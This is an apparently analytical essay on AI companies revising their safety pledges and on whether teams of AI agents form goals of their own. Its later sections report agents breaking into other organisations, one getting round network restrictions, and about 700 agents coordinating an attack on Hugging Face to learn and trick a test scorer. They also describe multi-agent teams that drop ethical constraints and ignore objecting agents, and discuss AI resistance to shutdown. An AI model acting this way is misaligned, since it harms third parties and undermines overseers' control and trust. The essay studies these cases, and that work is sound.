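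We know much less about how often such conditions are enough, because the best-known examples are the organisations that lasted. For every Carlsberg, there may have been dozens of companies with equally serious founders that closed within a few years and that few researchers have heard of. To estimate the odds, researchers would have to record companies' purposes when they open and follow all of them, including those that fail.

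## Have AI companies kept their founding principles?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each published a purpose or a list of limits before they knew how much money AI would bring in. All three have since rewritten part of what they published. A company can change a pledge for reasons other than competition, so such a rewrite doesn't prove that competition caused it, as critics often claim.

Suppose the filter-maker pledged in 2023 to test every filter, and in 2026 it cuts the pledge to half of them. It may have lost too much money to cheaper rivals. It may have learned, for example, that its test misses the most dangerous contaminant, so the money would do more good elsewhere. Or the pledge may never have required it to test every filter, because it had promised tests only "where practical".

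If competitive pressure explains the change, the change should have come soon after a rival's success or while the company was raising money. If new information explains it, the company's leaders should be able to name something they did not know in 2023 that would have changed their minds even without rivals. If the pledge was never firm, its original wording probably contains a way out, and the company probably never gave up anything to keep it. More than one explanation can be true. For example, if the company had promised to test for as long as its rivals did, the pledge would have contained a way out, and competition would have given the company a reason to use it.

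### OpenAI's non-profit and its investors

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit that depended on donations. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation promised technology that would benefit the public, which it would try to release as open source "when applicable". In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm, controlled by the non-profit's board, to raise more capital. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

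OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. A former director later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had fired him soon left. The chapter calls employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits "superstakeholders". The non-profit had stopped shareholders from choosing the board, but it could not run an AI company without researchers. The employees' shares gave them a reason to want Altman back, although many may also have thought the board had made a mistake.

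In late 2024 OpenAI planned a new structure in which the non-profit would hold shares but give up control. After discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the non-profit would keep control. The restructuring took effect that October. The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the two have the same mission.

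Under the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum, which OpenAI signed, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares. The board can also remove them, though Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by critics of the restructuring, points out that this power is not exclusive. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes conditions that Delaware added. The company's directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests on questions of safety and security, and a committee of the non-profit can halt the release of a model. The rule for directors is stricter than ordinary benefit-corporation law, which only requires them to balance such concerns against stockholders' interests. These safeguards depend on the Foundation's willingness to overrule the company,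 however, and nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

OpenAI no longer caps its investors' profits. Its *Our structure* describes the Foundation's stake as conventional equity, which rises in value in proportion with everyone else's. Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission* reported that the stake was about 26 per cent of the company and was then worth about $130 billion. Under the old cap, if investors had put in $10 billion, all with a limit of 100 times their investment, they would have received the first $1 trillion the company ever paid out, and the non-profit would have received everything after that.

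| Total paid out | Non-profit's part under the cap | Non-profit's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The figures are only illustrative, because the real caps varied between investors. But they show that the non-profit gained if OpenAI does fairly well and lost if AI makes its owners extremely rich, which is the outcome the cap was meant for.

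OpenAI says that the new structure lets it raise capital and attract talent, so competition for both seems to explain much of the change. New information probably contributed too, since few people in 2015 knew how expensive large models would become. Even a monopolist would have had to pay for the computers, though it could have bought them more slowly. The cap was written into investors' contracts, but the non-profit's directors, who had the most reason to enforce it, agreed to give it up. They kept control of the company after months of talks with two public officials who could have objected to the deal, which suggests that outside enforcement helped them do so.

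The courts have not settled whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose. Elon Musk, who helped fund the non-profit and now owns a rival AI company, sued in 2024. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that in May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that he had brought his claims about the charity too late. Jurors who reached that answer had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge adopted their finding two days later, but Musk's competition claims continued.

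### Anthropic's trust and its pledge to pause

Dario Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic as a more safety-focused alternative. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. To protect that purpose from investors, it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares. Under the plan described in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* in 2025, these shares would let the trustees elect three of the company's five directors. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another.

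The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who neglects them, but Anthropic's trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Anthropic's lawyers say that the company can sue the trustees, as can stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The chapter calls this odd, because stockholders might sue trustees who damage the business but would be unlikely to sue those who allow something unsafe and profitable. The trust also has no power over the staff and suppliers on whom Anthropic depends, so the chapter predicts that the company will drift towards profit despite the trust.

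Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

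Anthropic mainly justified its retreat by citing a collective action problem. It argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, so if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, it would fall behind and the world might be no safer. This is Dewatripont and Tirole's replacement logic, and Anthropic could use it equally well to justify another retreat.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the company could always revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the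 system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. A reader could fairly call that a promise, although promises are usually explicit.

Critics dispute the employee's account. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* looked up an earlier essay that described this type of commitment as a promise to delay AI development if necessary until safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be rather weird if this silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same essay also discussed the danger that only responsible companies would keep such commitments. Other people never trusted the policy, and in the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* they argue about whether Eliezer Yudkowsky had ever believed in it.

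By Anthropic's own account, then, the change was a response to competitors. Between 2023 and 2026 it learned that rivals and governments would not adopt equivalent rules soon, but that would not have mattered to a company without rivals. There is little evidence of what Anthropic gave up to keep the pledge. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards with a new model, Claude Opus 4, without announcing a pause, so outsiders never saw whether it would have stopped if the safeguards had not been ready.

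### Google and weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed things that Google would not build, including weapons and any surveillance tools that violated international norms. Later that year, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

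In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead its development, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law, but they do not rule out weapons.

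The lost contract suggests that the old limit did constrain Google in 2018, even if it was not the company's only reason for withdrawing. Lack of money cannot explain why Google dropped the limit, since its parent company made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, but competition may still have mattered. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and by the end of that year both it and Anthropic had partners in the defence industry. Hassabis and Manyika cited a change in the world, the rivalry between states, and someone could sincerely conclude from it that refusing to build weapons had become wrong. Knowing which military work Google has turned down since would help show whether it dropped the limit for that reason or because it wanted contracts.

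### What the companies held back in 2026

The same three explanations apply when a company becomes more careful. It may pause on principle, but it may also pause because it has had an accident or expects a regulator to act.

OpenAI stopped some training for just over two weeks in the summer, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* OpenAI said it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted some evaluations and training, and on 30 November that it had delayed its next model.

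| Company | What it held back in 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training, for about two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Its AI agents had attacked another company in July |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and some riskier training, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, from September | An agent had got round network restrictions |
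| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident, by its own account |

The first four followed an accident or a failed test. They may still be sincere, because a company that cared about safety would react to such events, but one that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation would also have had reason to. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is particularly hard to interpret. Few customers want a model that exceeds its instructions, so shelving it is more like withdrawing a product customers dislike than like paying for tests they never see.

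The most informative case is Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making the next one more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would equal nearly half its lead.

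The delay may have cost Anthropic less than it seems. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that month, as the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes. The company had also just gone public, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Its share price rose 5 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not panic.

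The timing doesn't rule out concern about regulators either. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, points out that Democrats would take control of Congress in January and that some of their leaders want AI legislation. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite short-term disadvantages, but says that at other times it does not.

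Employees also applied pressure. Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, links its central phrase to "Pacing the Frontier", a letter by employees. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic the same week because he thought the industry put competition ahead of safety. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but companies that compete for scarce researchers have to take notice of both. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used the same bargaining power to reverse a decision that the board said it had made for the mission.

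### Why a leader may want a rule and not act alone

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack in July. Anthropic would take one step alone, giving independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He wanted companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of development with government support, followed by an attempt at a global agreement. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

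A simple game explains why someone might hold this position. Companies A and B would each earn $10 billion a year if they worked at the same speed. If one races while the other slows down, it takes $6 billion of the other's earnings. Each company that races also adds to the risk of disaster, and each chief executive would give up $4 billion a year to prevent that addition, whichever company causes it. After subtracting $4 billion for each company that races, the outcomes are worth the following to the two executives, in billions of dollars:

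| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A races | A 12, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

A's executive is better off by 2 if A races, whatever B does, and the same is true for B's executive. Both companies therefore race and each executive ends up with 2, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both companies slowed down. A law could make both slow down, so either executive can campaign for it while racing without being a hypocrite.

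More generally, let g be the business gain from racing and h the executive's concern about the added risk. He slows down alone only if h is greater than g. If h is greater than zero, he prefers a rule that binds both companies. We therefore learn very little about how much someone cares from a call for regulation, and more from a decision to slow down alone. The game also suggests why Anthropic might make a pause conditional on having a lead. If A is far enough ahead that racing would gain it only $3 billion, the same executive, whose concern is still $4 billion, will slow down without waiting for B.

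However, an executive with no concern at all may also want a rule. Company A would benefit from compulsory audits if they kept out a third company that was about to enter and take $3 billion from it. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes this objection, calling Amodei's plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing the race. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* also objects to the choice of evaluators. It traces links between Anthropic and METR, the non-profit that Amodei suggested, and reports that Anthropic has since hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

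The terms of a proposal are better evidence of an executive's motives than his support for regulation, because an executive who wanted only protection would choose terms that hurt others more than himself. The terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are mixed. According to Mynavi News, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up would face them only once it had nearly caught up. They include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successor, which would restrict Anthropic at least as much as anyone. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) had criticised the September essay for ignoring legal liability, which would cost Anthropic money. The sequel says that companies should remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. Compulsory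 audits would still be a greater burden for a newcomer than for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

### What rivals and governments did

Altman agreed within a day and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis said that the essay pointed towards the right path. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies to control the technology. Apart from Altman's promise, these statements did not commit anyone to much. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, the last shortly before Anthropic disclosed its delay. If so, Anthropic slowed down while Google raced, at least briefly.

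An agreement between AI companies to slow down may be illegal. On 18 September four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company under American competition law. They allege that Amodei's essay was an offer to restrict output and that his rivals' posts accepted it. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The law firm Vinson & Elkins believes that rivals may test models together and share information about threats, but that a pact to slow innovation is close to the core of what the law forbids (Legal 500, *Demandados por querer ir más despacio*, 2026). Two former competition officials agree that companies need no exemption to cooperate on safety. Altman likewise said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before it started.

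According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging". Trump also rejected the slowdown itself. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* says China's Global Times saw the slowdown as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

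Instead, the administration persuaded six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to sign a voluntary accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, under a timetable agreed on 3 December, each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027. These measures could help companies check one another's promises, which matters because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals have. But the published milestones do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

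Anthropic says that it will delay its next model again if its security and alignment are not good enough in January. The company was in a strong position at the time of the first delay and probably had less to gain from racing. If Google or OpenAI has overtaken it by January, a second delay would be much better evidence that the principle still guides its decisions.

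## Does a system of many AI agents have goals of its own?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. Neither company had wanted the break-ins. Hundreds of agents took part at OpenAI, so it is hard to say whether the goal belonged to each agent, to the models they were copies of, or to the group they formed.

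### Which unit could have the goal?

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a company can run thousands of copies of it at once. Each copy may handle many separate conversations. Copies of different models can also work as a team, with shared files that outlast any one copy.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up her internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and work with some cheap agents based on a third model. Three months later the FBI knocks on her door because her home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, and the other systems insist they followed their instructions.

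Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identification" for tracing the break-in to a responsible person. Thick identification means dividing the AI systems into agents that each have stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. They illustrate it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame when Betty does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. The law then has to punish both, and should treat them as one agent.

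The same question affects how an AI might react to being switched off. If all copies of a model share one goal, other copies can still pursue it after a conversation ends. But if each conversation has its own goal, ending the conversation shuts down the agent that has that goal. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, partly to make them less likely to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that preserving weights won't reduce this resistance if the goal belongs to a conversation or a team.

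We need to know the goals to count the agents, but we usually infer goals from the behaviour of something whose boundaries we have already drawn, so the reasoning is circular. With the test of Jørgensen and colleagues, an investigator can avoid this by trying several boundaries and keeping the one that best predicts what happens when circumstances change. As their actor-critic example showed, the best boundary may contain parts that each have a different goal from the whole.

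Arbel and colleagues propose creating clear boundaries rather than looking for existing ones. Their algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would be a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold money and computing power, and agents would need the A-corp's digital certificate to act in its name. An AI manager needs resources whatever its goal is, so it would share control only with agents it expected to have the same goal. A-corps whose managers chose the wrong agents would waste their resources and eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the surviving A-corps would have coherent goals and would respond to fines.

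This may overstate the effect of selection. Jensen and Meckling's factory owner tolerates some disloyalty because preventing it would cost more than it saved, and an AI manager would face the same calculation. Arbel and colleagues accept that junior agents may have other goals, but expect those agents to have little power. But the firms Cyert and March described had unresolved conflicts at the top, and many such firms last for decades.

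### Companies and AI systems as artificial agents

Christian List thinks that AI systems can be agents for much the same reasons as companies. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) applies the functional standard from his book with Pettit to both, and describes a company as a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) adds that we have good reason to regard something as an agent if treating it as one explains its behaviour much better than any alternative. A thermostat and a simple chess program both fail this test.

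One objection is that language models have no stable beliefs or goals, because they merely produce statistically likely text and may contradict themselves when a question is rephrased. List answers that accurate beliefs are useful for predicting text, so training a model to predict text could produce them. He cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found representations of space and time inside language models that stayed much the same when the prompts varied. We therefore need to investigate whether a particular system has beliefs before ruling it out.

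*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes two further objections. Manuel Velasquez argues that only a conscious mind literally has intentions, and that we speak of corporations as if they had them. His objection matters for whether a company or an AI team "wants" something in the felt sense, but not for predicting what it will do. The second objection is harder to answer. Enactivists, who base agency on the way living things maintain themselves, say that an agent must set its own boundaries and have standards that come from its need to keep existing. Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros conclude that current language models are not agents.

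The enactivists' objection to List's comparison is probably the hardest to answer. A company hires and dismisses people and has to earn enough to survive, whereas a programmer usually decides which agents belong to an AI team and when the team stops running. But Pettit's bottle-righting robot didn't choose its boundaries either, and it still pursues its goal flexibly. The difference between companies and most AI systems is real, but it has more to do with where their goals come from than with whether they have any.

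List also concedes that people make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist. His theorem with Pettit about combining members' views therefore has no direct equivalent for a single AI system. It does apply to a team of AI agents, whose majority votes can contradict one another as the three directors' votes did. In this respect, an AI team is more like a company than a single model is, and its decisions could differ from those its members would make alone.

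### The same model alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether a system of many AI agents has goals of its own. They gave the same tasks to single agents and to AI organisations, which are groups of agents with different roles that communicate and work towards a common goal. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a published specification of how they should behave, so one might expect several Claude agents to catch one another's lapses.

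Each of the 12 tasks put a business goal in conflict with that specification. In ten of them, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these on large enforcement actions by ten American federal agencies. One client, for example, was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. Countrywide Financial had pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending and paid a $335 million settlement. Agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and had to simulate a discussion between them before writing its proposal. An AI judge then scored the proposals for business value and, separately, for ethics, using criteria adapted from Claude's specification.

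In the other two tasks, a team of AI programmers built software. A project manager divided up the work, and the coding agents approved one another's parts. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues scored these tasks without a judge, by running the programs and counting views and false articles for the first, and costs and missed cases for the second.

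With the model Claude Opus 4.1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters also scored the ethics of 74 proposals, without knowing which came from teams. They gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72. The AI judge's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap.

Most of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams remained when Shen and colleagues left out refusals, which were more common among single agents and received a perfect ethics score. The gap shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale, so about 78 per cent of it remained. On a task about selling painkillers, for instance, single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 5.16 for ethics, compared with 3.42 for teams.

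### How a team loses a constraint

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two explanations. The first is the division of labour. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that prepared financial projections or searched the web did their tasks without considering ethics. The manager had not included the general constraint in their instructions. A single agent, which could see the whole problem, always discussed the ethics. Human firms lose sight of aims in a similar way when managers divide up a plan.

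The effect is visible in the software for the news task, where 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines. Of the 50 teams, 37 relied on a language model alone. Dividing the labour also helped teams try a wider range of methods, which may partly explain why they did better on the business goals.

The second explanation is that agents in the consultancy ignored emails from colleagues that objected and then stopped writing to them, so those willing to continue wrote the final proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five agents independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing a job. If the team works around any agent that refuses, it abandons the job only when all five do, which happens about once in 400 jobs. If any agent could stop the work, the team would abandon 83 per cent of jobs. Real copies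 of one model would agree more often, so the difference would be smaller, but the team's conduct would still depend on how it handles refusals.

Reviewers in the software team often failed to raise ethical concerns. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had built a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may assume that ethics is somebody else's job. They also report that adding more review alone did not eliminate the problem.

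They then varied the consultancy's structure, size, roles and lines of communication across 90 versions. The gap did not depend strongly on any of these. It is therefore less likely that one bad organisational design caused the gap, though the messages alone cannot show how much each of the two explanations contributed.

### Where the gap closed

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table gives the average difference between teams and single agents, so a negative number means teams scored lower.

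| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |

The gap between single agents and teams nearly disappeared in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, both became more careful by about the same amount, so the gap remained. Better training of the individual model can therefore fix the team's behaviour, but not reliably.

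OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between teams and single agents. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Those scores were based on Claude's specification, so Shen and colleagues also built a judge based on OpenAI's. With that judge, teams and single agents differed in only some scenarios. GPT-5-mini's teams did much worse than single agents on the business goals, partly because the agents could not reliably send emails in the right format.

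The consultancy results also depend mainly on an AI judge. Its scores agreed only moderately with those of the human raters (a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and the raters were crowdworkers, not specialists in ethics or law. The results show that testing a model alone can miss problems that arise when it works in a team, but they don't show how often teams behave worse in ordinary work, because Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which doing harm is advantageous.

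### A different goal or a missing constraint?

A team might score lower on ethics because it has a goal that a single agent does not have, or because it has stopped taking harm into account. Suppose a bank asks for a lending plan and there are three to choose from.

| Plan | Profit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fair lending | 6 | 1 |
| Discriminatory lending | 10 | 7 |
| Discriminatory lending at badly chosen rates | 4 | 9 |

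An agent that subtracts harm from profit picks the first plan, which it values at 5. If it stops subtracting harm, it picks the second. Only an agent that wanted to discriminate would pick the third, because doing so means giving up profit. Nothing in Shen and colleagues' results suggests that their teams would pick the third plan. Where Claude teams scored lower on ethics, they scored higher on business, as we would expect if they had stopped counting harm. But because harm was profitable in these tasks, there were few chances to see whether a team would give up profit to cause it.

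In another sense, the team that picks the second plan does have a different goal. In practice it now pursues only profit, although perhaps neither its developer nor its members chose that. The practical question is how the team would react if somebody restored the constraint to every agent's instructions. It should follow the constraint again if it had merely lost it, but would look for a way round it if it treated the constraint as an obstacle.

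The treatment of objectors could be a sign of the second kind of team. But the other agents may have stopped emailing the objectors only because they contributed nothing to the proposal. An experimenter could test this by adding an agent that fails to deliver its work because of a technical fault. If the others stopped emailing it just as quickly, that would suggest they were reacting to missing work rather than to objections. If they kept emailing it but not the objectors, that would be better evidence that the team was protecting its plan.

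### The attack on Hugging Face

Shen and colleagues set up their teams deliberately, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents organised itself during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they started looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used the same message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

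The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and had nothing to do with their assigned tasks. They joined because they thought it would help the others' research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them quickly took part.

The group developed a rough organisation. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. The agents adopted signals for claiming a shared resource and for pausing or vetoing an operation, but they still sometimes came into conflict. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances in the test to get information that the others needed.

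Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents' written reasoning also may not reveal what caused their behaviour, as Grinbaum (2026) warns in *The Hermon Moment*.

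### Was it a group agent?

The group had something like a shared belief. Agents on the board thought the scorer would check how each of them had reached its answer, and they spent days looking for ways around this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. A false belief that guides hundreds of agents is good evidence of a representation, because the real scorer cannot explain what they did.

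The group also had something like a goal. When one way of tricking the scorer failed, agents tried others, and newcomers continued projects that earlier agents had begun. Grinbaum stresses that the agents treated the group's expectations as reasons to act. One agent wrote, "We should obey collective", hesitated, and gave in after another agent reminded it of its promise. This resembles Pettit's requirement that members knowingly go along with what the group asks of them.

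But each agent with an impossible task had its own reason to want a trick that would work for everyone. List says that workers on strike or villagers who build something together do not form a group agent merely by cooperating, and the same could be true here. The risky experiments are the best evidence that the agents did more than cooperate, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budget, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose, so such agents gave up very little by taking part.

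The group also lacked much of what List and Pettit expect of a group agent. It had no fixed membership and no common procedure for making decisions, so nothing ensured that its projects were consistent with one another. Grinbaum's description of it as "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation" seems about right. For a few days the group wanted, in the behavioural sense, to trick the scorer, but it would be a stretch to say it had settled aims of its own.

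Alternatively, the disposition may have belonged to the models. The agents were copies of a few models, and copies in similar situations tend to make similar choices, so most could have joined the attack without any collective decision. Some evidence supports this. Agents had set up a separate message board about five hours before the main one, and OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unauthorised boards in training since May. If the models are inclined to form such groups, closing a board will break up the group using it, but new copies will probably start another.

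Researchers could try to separate these explanations in a sealed simulation. They could give the old messages to copies of an unrelated model and see whether those copies took up the unfinished projects. If they did, the shared record would be enough to sustain the goal after every original member had gone. The researchers could also give new copies of the original models an empty board. If these copies started similar projects, the goal would come more from the models than from the group.

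## Do training and competition change an AI's goals as markets change a firm's?

If copies of a model keep forming unauthorised groups, that tendency probably comes from how the developer trained the model. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict text. They then train it to succeed at tasks and follow written principles, such as a behaviour specification that requires honesty. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. If dishonest answers score higher than honest ones, the model is in much the same position as the filter-maker.

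### A company, a person and an AI model

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) compares three systems whose principles may conflict with their incentives. The first is a company with a humanitarian mission that also has to make money. The second is a person who thinks of herself as altruistic but also wants her colleagues' approval. The third is a future AI model that its developer trains mostly to complete difficult tasks and partly to follow a specification.

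| | Company | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection from outside | The market | Natural selection | The developer trying different models and training methods |
| Change within one system | Responding to incentives over several years | Learning during her lifetime | Training |
| Principles it uses to judge plans | Mission statement and codes of conduct | What she tells herself about her ethics | The specification |
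| Slow decisions | Meetings and messages | Conscious thought | Written reasoning |

The first two rows correspond to market selection and adaptation. Kokotajlo thinks companies and people often behave similarly, ruling out whatever clearly conflicts with their principles and then choosing the remaining option that brings the most profit, power or status. A filter-maker that behaved this way would never knowingly ship a poisonous filter, but would shorten a test if the evidence for the longer one was debatable.

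The row on principles assumes that the system uses them. But a firm may publish a mission statement without acting on it, and a model may never have learned what its specification says. Kokotajlo describes a small program that researchers trained to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the program went past it to the corner. The program had never learned the intended goal, so training hadn't corrupted it.

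### When principles cost reward

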